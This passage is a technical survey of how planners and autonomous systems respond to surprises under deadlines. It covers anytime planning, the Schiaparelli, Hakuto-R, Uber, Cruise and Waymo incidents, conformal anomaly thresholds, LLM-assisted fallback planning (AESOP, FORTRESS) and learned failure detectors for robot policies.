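Suppose plan A needs two more seconds of computing and must start within three, while plan B needs three more and must start within six. A has a 70 per cent chance of success and B 80 per cent, independently of each other. If the planner begins with B, A will have expired by the time B is finished, so the chance of success is 80 per cent. If it begins with A, it still has time for B, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. The planner should begin with A, even though A is less likely to succeed, because A expires sooner.

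Finding the best order is too slow in general, so the planner uses an approximate rule, favouring the work that delay would harm most. The rule depends on estimates that may be poor, especially early in the search.

Sometimes a planner cannot finish a complete plan in time. Coles and colleagues give the example of a driverless car with a truck backing towards it. The car should move out of the way first and plan its route afterwards. Their planner can start an action before it has found the rest of the plan.

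Starting an action is irreversible, and it rules out every partial plan that begins differently. The planner therefore compares the estimated chance of success after the action with the chance if it waits. It acts only if acting raises the chance by more than a set margin and it has already explored at least ten states beyond the action. With a margin of 0.1, it would act to raise the chance from 0.5 to 0.65, but not to 0.55. If an action looks promising but the planner has explored too few states beyond it, the planner first concentrates its search there.

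The researchers tested this on factory delivery problems from the RoboCup Logistics League, with one, two or three simulated robots. Acting early solved more problems when the simulated processor was slow. The advantage shrank as the processor became faster, because the planner could then finish before it had to act. When the researchers removed the requirement to explore ten states first, waiting for a complete plan did better on the faster processors. In an office delivery test, nearly every version solved nearly every problem.

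These tests measured time by counting the states explored and assuming a fixed number per second. This made them repeatable, but it removed the variation in running time that a system with hard deadlines has to allow for. Actions in the simulation always worked and took the expected time. Coles and colleagues say they are still a long way from using the method on real robots. The planner is meant to raise the chance of finishing by the deadline, but it doesn't guarantee it. It also doesn't require a path to safety before it acts, so an early action could lead to a dead end.

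### Agents that schedule their own plans

Traldi and colleagues combine planning and processor scheduling in their real-time belief–desire–intention agents. Like PRS, these agents keep track of their beliefs, their goals (desires) and the plans they have committed to (intentions).

The 2022 design has three layers. The top layer chooses a goal and looks for a stored plan that can achieve it by the deadline. If there is none, it calls a temporal planner and stores the new plan. The middle layer checks that the processor has enough capacity for the plan's tasks and monitors the conditions that each action needs. The bottom layer runs the tasks, using a method such as earliest-deadline-first scheduling.

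One test shows why the middle layer is necessary. The planner produced a plan for two robots that met every deadline in its model and would reach the goal in 600 time units. But the planner had not accounted for the robots sharing a processor, and at the fourth step their simultaneous actions needed more computing than the processor could supply. The agent detected this and rejected the plan.

The agent has no such check on its own deliberation. Traldi and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule leaves out the time spent planning and running the reasoning cycle. The agent also responds to outside events only after its scheduled tasks finish. In one recorded run, a player added a second robot at time 15, and the agent detected it at time 20, when the current action ended. An aircraft built this way might not respond to a new danger for 30 seconds if its current tasks took that long.

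Their planner, OPTIC, is also the basis of the one that Coles and colleagues used. Combining the two designs would let an agent count planning time against its deadlines. The agent would still need a worst-case time for the search, or a safe response ready in case the search did not finish in time.

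## Landers and driverless cars in unforeseen situations, 2016–2026

Most of the tests described so far used faults that researchers had chosen. Accident investigations cover unplanned failures, often with enough recorded data to reconstruct them to within a fraction of a second. They are good evidence of how a system fails but poor evidence of how often, because they leave out the surprises that the system handled well.

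To respond in time, an agent has to sense a change, recognise that its plan no longer fits, choose a suitable response and finish it before the deadline. Two landers and cars from three companies failed at different steps in five incidents between 2016 and 2025.

### Why a lander has no safe mode

Safe mode is usually a good fallback for a spacecraft in trouble between planets. The spacecraft stops nonessential work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and its antenna towards Earth, and waits for engineers to find the fault. Remote Agent's standby state on Deep Space 1 served the same purpose. Engineers may have days to respond, because a cruising spacecraft is in no immediate danger of a collision.

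During a landing, waiting leads to a crash. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli module had about six minutes between entering the Martian atmosphere and reaching the ground, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). A radio signal takes at least three minutes each way between Mars and Earth, so even an instant reply to a call for help would have arrived at about the time of landing. The module also could not pause its descent. It had no way to climb back into space, and switching off its engines to save fuel would have made it fall.

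### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli's purpose was to test a landing system for a later Mars mission. It crashed on 19 October 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, gives the inquiry's timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The module releases its parachute, and just over a second later it rotates faster than its sensor can measure |
| 14:46:03 | It drops its front heat shield |
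| 14:46:19 | It switches on its radar altimeter |
| 14:46:46 | The radar has conflicted with the module's other estimates for over five seconds, and the software uses it anyway |
| 14:46:49 | The module drops its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | It fires its thrusters |
| 14:46:54 | It shuts them off about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | It hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

The module calculated which way it was pointing by adding up its measured rotation. When the rotation exceeded the sensor's range, the sensor set a flag. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the module was turning steadily at the highest rate the sensor could measure. The module was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second. These swings largely cancelled out, but the assumed rotation kept adding up, so the estimated direction was wrong by about 165 degrees.

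The engineers believed the flag stayed up for only 15 ms, but nobody had measured this when the supplier delivered the sensor. Simulations before the flight had shown that rotation at 150 degrees per second was possible. At that rate, 15 ms of false rotation adds just over 2 degrees, and adding 165 degrees takes more than a second.

The radar itself worked. The software multiplied the radar's distance readings by the cosine of the module's tilt to get a height. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km would become a height of about −3.6 km, far below the ground.

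Because of this false height, the module seemed low enough for the software to release the parachute. The software then shut off the thrusters because the module's total energy seemed to be below a set threshold. The energy per kilogram is gh + v²/2, where g is gravitational acceleration, h is height and v is speed. With Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², a height of −3.6 km contributes about −13,300 J/kg, while even a speed of 100 m/s contributes only 5,000 J/kg. The thrusters therefore ran for 3 seconds instead of 30.

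The software detected the conflict between the radar and the estimate. Its designers had assumed that any such conflict would come from a faulty radar, but they had also reasoned that the module could not land without the radar, so they programmed the software to use the reading regardless. The software did not check the estimated direction. The failure was therefore in recognising the fault and choosing a response. Lack of time was not the main problem, since the radar had been on for 30 seconds when the module dropped its parachute.

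A diagnosis program such as Livingstone would have compared several explanations, if its model allowed for an error in the estimated direction. Simpler checks would also have helped. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground when, according to the estimated direction, it was pointing at the sky, and the calculated height had dropped from several kilometres to below zero in a second. The inquiry recommended checking for such contradictions. These checks require less foresight than a list of faults, because an altitude below the ground is impossible whatever caused the error.

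A check is useful only if the system has an alternative action to take when the check fails. The inquiry believed that Schiaparelli could potentially have landed by using the radar to work out its direction, with a simpler set of control modes. Nobody built that design, and the module never demonstrated the final, engine-powered part of the descent, but the inquiry's judgement suggests that the necessary information was on board.

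The violent swinging was predictable too. ESA's simulations left out changes in the parachute's area as it opened at supersonic speed, so running them many times with random variations could not reveal the effect of those changes. A more detailed NASA model produced many cases that exceeded the sensor's range. Tolker-Nielsen also blames a lack of funds, which led the project to give up its backup electronics, and pressure to meet the launch date, which encouraged shortcuts in handling faults.

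The inquiry adds that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 ms. The other weaknesses would then probably not have been discovered. A successful landing can therefore hide a poor response to surprises, which is one reason accident records cannot give a reliable failure rate.

### A correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japan time. ispace (2023) reports that the lander began its descent at 00:40 from about 100 km and passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground fell away by about 3 km. The altitude sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in height above the surface, but the software treated this as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

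At about 01:43, the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as planned. Its software estimated an altitude of zero, but the lander was still about 5 km up. At 1 m/s, descending that far would have taken about 83 minutes, longer than the whole descent so far. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

The software had a filter that rejected any reading too far from its own altitude estimate. This is a sensible precaution against a broken sensor, but it can also permanently reject readings from a working one. Suppose a filter rejects readings that differ from the estimate by more than 1 km. The estimate is 10 km when the lander crosses a cliff and the ground below drops by 3 km, so the sensor now reads 13 km and the filter rejects the reading. Only the sensor could correct the estimate, so the estimate stays 3 km too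 low. When the lander has descended another 5 km, the estimate is 5 km and the sensor reads 8 km, so the filter rejects the reading again.

According to SpaceNews, the sensor and the lander's motion-based estimate had agreed before the lander reached the rim. A better filter might have started accepting the sensor's readings again once they had been consistent with each other for some time. That rule would also accept readings from a sensor with a constant error, so a designer would want another check, such as comparing the readings with a map of the ground below.

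In both crashes, the altimeter was right and the lander's internal estimate was wrong, but the software treated the altimeter as the source of the conflict. Schiaparelli was programmed to use the reading anyway, and Hakuto-R to reject it. Deciding in advance which source to trust is therefore unsafe unless the designer has good reason to rule out errors in that source. CIRCA's state checks also rely on correct observations, so they would have missed both errors unless the plan treated the false altitude itself as a warning.

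The cliff was unexpected only because ispace had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. The company's many landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Changing a plan can thus create unplanned-for states even when the environment is the same.

The company's second lander also failed, in June 2025. JST (2025), Japan's science and technology agency, reports that data stopped when the lander was 192 m up and moving faster than expected, possibly because an altitude sensor had malfunctioned. If so, the first lander's filter guarded against a real danger, and removing the filter would not have been a complete solution.

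### A test car that waited before braking

A car can usually stop, so driverless cars have a rough equivalent of safe mode. Engineers call it a minimal risk condition, and the car reaches it by a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the industry definition requires a stable stop that reduces crash risk but does not have to minimise it. A stop on a railway crossing, for example, could be worse than driving on.

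Uber's test cars depended mainly on a person in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

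| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software classified her as | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | Stationary or travelling along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane | None |
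| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path | Starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when she was about 350 feet away. The software failed to recognise that she was crossing because it discarded her past positions whenever it changed its classification of her. Without those positions, it could not calculate her direction of movement. Its design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Such a crossing was foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

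Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s², or by increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. It then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the car could still avoid a collision within the braking limits after one second, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

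Within those limits, a car travelling at about 45 mph needs roughly 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at a steady speed. The software first placed the woman fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 m away and it was too late to stop. The car travelled 19 of those 22 metres during the delay that followed.

Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference. The following estimates assume that braking starts 1.2 seconds before impact, that the brakes respond immediately, and that the car is already slowing at 1 m/s² for its next turn:

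| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s² each second | About 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s² each second | About 22 mph |

Uber adopted the last rate after the crash. Even at that rate, avoiding the collision altogether would have required earlier recognition or harder braking. Police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road.

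The car also had a simpler fallback, an automatic emergency braking system that Volvo had built in and that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it when its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors. Still, a Simplex-style design would have kept such a fallback available and specified which system had priority.

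The human operator was the remaining safeguard. She looked down six seconds before impact and did not look back at the road until one second before it. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB considers her distraction the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. But a person watching a system that seldom needs help has no guaranteed response time, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

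After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to account for pedestrians crossing between junctions. It also removed the delay, left Volvo's system switched on and limited test speeds to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but this may not hold at higher speeds, since a car at 25 mph needs far less room to stop than one at 45 mph.

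Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death is too few to calculate a reliable rate of deaths per trip. The number of trips also doesn't show how many jaywalkers the software avoided, or how often an operator had to avoid one instead.

### When pulling over was the wrong response

A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after another car had knocked her into its path. It stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Koopman bases his timeline on an engineering investigation that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent:

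| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands steering and braking |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode |
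| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The first failure was the car's slow response before impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it started about half a second later. Its software had been tracking both her and the other car, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

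Second, the software failed to recognise what had happened and classified the collision as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

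After a collision, Cruise's software would in many cases pull the car over out of traffic and in others keep it where it was, depending on how it assessed the collision, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Pulling over can be reasonable after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but it caused further injury when a person was under the car. The software already had a safer response, staying where it was, but didn't use it because it had assessed the collision wrongly. Cruise filed a recall for this defect on 7 November 2023. The recall covered 950 driving systems, any of which could have made the same error.

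Remote staff could not have prevented the pullover. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that the software had enough evidence that a pedestrian had been struck to require their approval before moving. The car would then have had to stay still until somebody answered, and a stationary car can block other traffic. San Francisco officials were already in dispute with Cruise over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews.

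A wheel-slip check stopped the dragging. It detected abnormal movement and put the car into a mode that slowed it to a stop, without identifying the trapped pedestrian. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check is a small example of a fallback that works even when the cause of a problem is unknown. But it acted late and took three seconds to stop the car. The dragging would not have happened if the car had stayed still after its first stop.

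California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the pedestrian. Operators hold much of the evidence about how their cars respond to surprises, so gaps in the public record may reflect what they chose not to report.

### Many cars asking for help at once

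In December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars encountered dark traffic lights at the same time during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that this was safe. The sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars had detected the situation and had a suitable response, but some could not get confirmation quickly enough.

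Remote assistance is a limited resource, like a processor. An illustrative fleet has 200 cars and ten remote staff. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Those requests add up to 100 minutes of work an hour, which keeps fewer than two staff busy on average. If the traffic lights then fail, every car reaches a dark junction after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation.

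Ten people can answer 20 requests a minute, so if 200 cars share them, each car gets an answer every ten minutes on average. The car drives for two of those minutes, spends half a minute getting its answer, and waits for the other seven and a half. To remove the queue, the company would need about 40 staff, enough for over 20 times the normal workload.

Figures from an ordinary day are a poor guide to the load during a power cut, because the cars' requests for help arrive together instead of at different times. The company can reduce the load by telling every car about the power cut once, so that each car does not have to request help at every junction. This requires someone to identify the shared cause and to be sure that the general instruction is safe at every junction where the cars will use it.

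A car can safely wait for remote help only in some places. A car stopped at the side of a quiet street can wait ten minutes, but one stopped in a junction may block a fire engine. A designer who relies on remote help therefore needs a worst-case waiting time for the busiest day and a place where the car can safely wait that long.

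## Learned monitors and slow reasoning under deadlines, 2023–2026

CIRCA could not detect unmodelled states, and Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to find such situations without anyone listing them in advance. A detector compares what an agent observes with records of its normal operation and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. An observation is out of distribution if the process that produced those records would be unlikely to produce it.

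An alarm shows only that something is unusual. A delivery drone may never have encountered a keyboard near its landing pad or a fire on the pad itself, but only the fire is a reason to land elsewhere. Some designs since 2023 therefore use a large language model (LLM) to judge whether the unusual thing matters. The answer can take several seconds, during which the drone is still flying.

### Measuring distance from past experience

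The detector passes each observation through a neural network, which converts it into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds of numbers. Similar observations should produce similar embeddings. The designer stores the embeddings of many observations from normal operation, and the detector measures how far each new embedding is from the nearest stored one.

A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

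similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

The distance score can then be 1 minus the highest similarity. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the stored ones are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new embedding of (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.96, so its score is 0.04. An embedding of (0, 1) has similarities of 0 and 0.6, so its score is 0.4, which means it is much further from past experience than the first.

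This calculation suits a hard deadline fairly well. A network of fixed size does about the same amount of arithmetic for every input of a given length, and the number of stored embeddings is known. An engineer could therefore work out a worst-case execution time, although most researchers report only averages.

The embedding must also capture what distinguishes the fault from normal operation. Landing gear that is down but not locked may look normal to a camera, in which case comparing images will not detect the fault.

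### Setting the alarm threshold

The designer still has to decide how large a score should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using held-out observations, which are normal ones that the designer has kept separate from the stored embeddings. If there are n of them and the designer will accept a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

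when the scores are in order from lowest to highest.

For example, ten held-out observations might have scores of 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.21. For a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, k = 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the tenth score, 0.21.

The guarantee holds because, if a new normal observation arises under the same conditions as the other ten, any of the 11 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new one therefore has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 per cent, of exceeding all the others. If the threshold were the ninth score, 0.18, the chance of exceeding it would be 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent.

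Lower limits on the false-alarm rate require more held-out observations. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99, and a limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer observations, k is larger than n and the rule gives no usable threshold.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. In the example, a burning landing pad with a score of 0.4 would raise an alarm, but another drone parked on the pad might score 0.12 and raise none. Conformal prediction can't limit such misses because the calibration data contain no hazards. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but it would miss about 91 per cent of hazards.

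The calculation also assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out and new observations is equally likely. This assumption may fail when a drone calibrated in summer meets its first snow. The false-alarm rate is then no longer guaranteed, even if the snow is harmless.

Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. A detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate that runs 20 times a second will raise one false alarm a second on average. The designer has to choose a response that the agent can repeat that often, or calibrate the detector on whole flights instead of single observations.

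### A fast check and a slow language model

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that slows the robot down and keeps several fallbacks available while an LLM assesses an anomaly. For a delivery drone, the fallbacks might be landing in a field or in a car park.

The fast check works from a text description. An object detector lists what the camera shows, the system adds the drone's task, and a small language model embeds the result. The check can therefore distinguish a drone on the ground from one on the landing pad, although both descriptions contain the same object. Sinha and colleagues usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the normal scores. This is simpler than conformal prediction but has no formal guarantee, which they suggest adding later.

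If the check raises an alarm, the system sends the description and the available fallbacks to a larger LLM. The LLM either has the drone continue or chooses a fallback.

A planner has to ensure that the chosen fallback is still possible when the answer arrives. It uses model predictive control, which plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Each fallback has a recovery region where the drone can remain safely, such as the ground in an empty field. At every step the planner calculates a normal trajectory and one recovery trajectory for each fallback it is keeping open, under these conditions:

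- Every trajectory obeys the drone's physical limits and safety rules.
- Each recovery trajectory reaches its region within T steps.
- The normal and recovery trajectories start with the same action, so taking one more normal step does not put the fallbacks out of reach.
- The recovery trajectories are identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the LLM is supposed to take.

After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery trajectories, which separate only when the LLM should have answered. In the simulation, T was 4 seconds and K was 1.5 seconds, which left 2.5 seconds to reach the chosen region. At its average speed of about 2.5 m/s, the drone could cover roughly 6 m in that time, so the planner had to keep it within about 6 m of every fallback offered to the LLM. This made the drone slow down and descend while it waited.

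Sinha and colleagues prove by induction that the drone always has at least one fallback and reaches the one the LLM chooses within T + 1 steps of the alarm. If valid recovery trajectories exist now, the drone can take their first action and the rest of each trajectory will still lead to its region. Because the drone can stay in the region once it arrives, the planner can complete the next plan by adding another step there. After an alarm the planner stops adding steps, so the drone has to arrive on time.

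The proof assumes that the LLM answers within K steps, that the fast check and planner finish within each step, and that the model of the drone's motion is exact. It guarantees only one fallback during normal flight. If only one were available, the LLM would have no alternative to choose from, but several usually remained available in the tests.

### Measured times and missed dangers

For the physical tests, Sinha and colleagues used a small drone with a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots. The LLMs ran on remote servers. They measured these times:

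| Component | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 25 ms | 2 ms |
| Small embedding model | 28 ms | 5 ms |
| Trajectory planner | 23 ms | 19 ms |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning in steps | 3.1 s | 0.85 s |
| GPT-4, reasoning in steps | 18.9 s | 3.9 s |

They concluded that the system could comfortably run ten times a second. On average, the three onboard components need 76 ms of each 100 ms cycle if they run one after another. If each took one standard deviation longer than its average in the same cycle, they would need 102 ms. These figures are based on typical running times, not worst-case ones.

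Sinha and colleagues also based the LLM's time limit on measurement. They sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 and set K at 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the response times, so about 25 of the queries exceeded the limit used in the proof. No answer was late during the flights, but if 5 per cent of answers are late, the chance of at least one late answer in 20 independent alarms is 64 per cent.

A timer could restore the bound. If no answer arrived by step K, the drone would go to a default fallback, which the planner has kept reachable. The default might still be a poor choice, such as a landing pad that another drone already occupies. The published algorithm has no timeout rule, and Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of fallback after a timeout to future work.

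In each of 500 simulated flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time. AESOP reached the fallback the LLM chose in every flight. A planner from 2023 that kept fallbacks reachable but ignored the LLM's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the LLM answered succeeded in 15 per cent. The comparison shows that the planner needs to allow for the LLM's delay. AESOP's perfect result follows from its proof, however, because the simulation satisfied the proof's assumptions, including an answer within 1.5 seconds. The test also didn't measure whether the LLM chose well.

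A separate test measured the LLMs' judgement using written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might encounter. GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and treated 10 per cent of the harmless ones as dangerous. GPT-3.5, which was fast enough for the physical drone, recognised 82 per cent and misjudged 28 per cent of the harmless ones. The drone planned only ten seconds ahead, so it could not have waited for GPT-4's average response.

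A dangerous anomaly also has to trigger the fast check before the LLM can assess it. If the check catches 95 per cent of dangers and the LLM recognises 89 per cent of those, the system responds to about 85 per cent of dangers, assuming independent errors. The LLM is still useful because it removes most false alarms. If the check wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal observations and the LLM misjudges 10 per cent of those, only 0.5 per cent of normal observations cause a needless diversion.

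On the air-taxi descriptions, the fast check with the small embedding model was 93 per cent accurate when its stored data represented nearly all the normal objects, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. A driving simulation was harder, and its anomalies included a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A larger embedding model detected 95 per cent of the anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms, while the small one detected 69 per cent.

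Those driving results used corrected lists of objects. With the object detector's own lists, even the larger model was only about 70 per cent accurate. The detector, trained on real photographs, often made errors on the simulated images. A text-based monitor can therefore repeat the errors of the perception software it is supposed to protect against.

The driving test also shows that false alarms increase without exchangeability. Sinha and colleagues removed the routes on which anomalies occurred from the stored data, so that the car was driving on unfamiliar roads. The false-alarm rate of a detector that embedded the images directly rose from 5 to 57 per cent. The text-based detector's rate rose less, to 19 per cent.

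On the physical drone, the system behaved as intended in four situations. It landed normally on a red box when the box was clear, and on a blue box when another drone occupied the red one. When both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. When a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, the LLM correctly had the drone continue.

Even these flights departed slightly from the model. The drone jumped upwards before landing on the blue box because the planner had not accounted for air pushing back from the surface below. The external tracking cameras also could not see the drone at that position. The jump did no harm, but the proof does not cover either effect.

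The LLMs in these tests are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. A better model alone does not solve the timing problem, because answers can vary in length and a network can delay them.

Another way to meet the deadline is to do the slow reasoning before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system from Stanford and NVIDIA that uses large models during normal operation to identify fallback goals and ways the robot could fail. When a monitor raises an alarm, a faster planner finds a path to one of those goals and avoids areas that seem unsafe. In tests, FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow reasoning models consulted on the spot, and improved a drone's safety and planning success.

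FORTRESS stores goals instead of the finished plans that CIRCA-II stored, so it can adapt the path to the robot's current position. The final planning step still needs a bound on its worst-case running time, and the models can prepare only for failures they predict.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

Many robots now learn by imitating people and act without an explicit plan. A neural network called a policy receives camera images and the robot's current position, and produces the next few movements. It has no list of preconditions to check, so Shakey's kind of execution monitoring is impossible. Even in a simple task, such as putting a square on a peg, one policy can fail in many ways. The square may slip early, slip late or land at an angle.

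*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector built from successful runs alone because collecting examples of every failure is impractical. Its best version learns to turn normal observations into random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation should produce a value far from zero, and the squared distance from zero is the alarm score.

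The scores naturally change during a task, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies with time:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h(t) is a margin. To set the margin, the method measures how far each held-out run rises above the average, scaled for the normal variation at each moment. It then applies the conformal ranking rule to the largest scaled rise from each run. If α is 5 per cent, a new successful run has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying below the threshold from start to finish. This keeps false alarms from accumulating over repeated checks, but it still doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

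Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the proportion of failures caught and the proportion of successes not flagged. The best method's score on each test averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on a physical robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These averages are somewhat optimistic because a designer has to choose one method in advance.

Even at 76 per cent, the detector would raise many false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose one run in ten fails, and the detector catches 76 per cent of failures and passes 76 per cent of successes. In 100 runs, it would catch seven or eight of the ten failures and stop about 22 of the 90 successful runs, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

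The detectors performed worse when conditions changed. The researchers gave the physical robot a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula, or a towel of a new colour. With thresholds from the original conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone must first know about the change and collect the data.

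FAIL-Detect's best score took 33 to 40 ms to compute at each step. An earlier method, STAC, took 1.45 seconds because it generated 256 possible sets of movements and checked whether successive predictions agreed. STAC usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished. Both times were measured on a powerful graphics processor and are not upper limits.

Vision-language-action models, a newer kind of robot policy, can attempt many tasks by following written instructions such as "pick up the marker and place it in the cup". *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. Treating every unfamiliar task as a failure would make the models useless for new tasks, so SAFE learns from both successful and failed runs.

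SAFE reads the policy's internal features, which are the numbers the policy computes just before it chooses a movement. In some policies, these numbers fall in the same region during failures at different tasks. A network with one or two layers converts them into a failure score, and a conformal threshold determines when to raise an alarm. Training requires only a label for whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

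On tasks it had not trained on, SAFE averaged a ROC-AUC of 78 per cent in simulation, compared with 74 for the best alternative. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. On a physical robot arm with 13 tasks, three held out in each trial, no method exceeded 64 per cent on the new tasks. The failures there were more varied, and the internal features did not separate as clearly. The lower figure is the better guide to how much the method can be trusted outside a simulation.

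The conformal guarantee did not hold reliably either. SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the promised level in two of five sets of tests and was higher in the other three. The researchers had to calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, which breaks the guarantee's assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable. A general-purpose robot will often face tasks that were not in its calibration data.

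SAFE adds less than 1 ms to each step, under 1 per cent of the time the policy needs, but its alarm may still come late. One version adds up its scores over time, so a failure may have to continue for many steps before the total crosses the threshold. Unlike CIRCA-II's checks, a learned detector has no fixed maximum delay and may never raise an alarm.

Later detectors are designed to locate the failure more precisely. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each moment of a run and compares the first alarm with when the failure began. The goal is to do this with few examples labelled moment by moment. *SAFECAST* (2026) keeps SAFE's design but changes the training and calibration data so that the detector copes better with new conditions. Both still use conformal thresholds. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of an action instead of recognising visible failures, which could allow a robot to avoid the failure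 rather than react to it.

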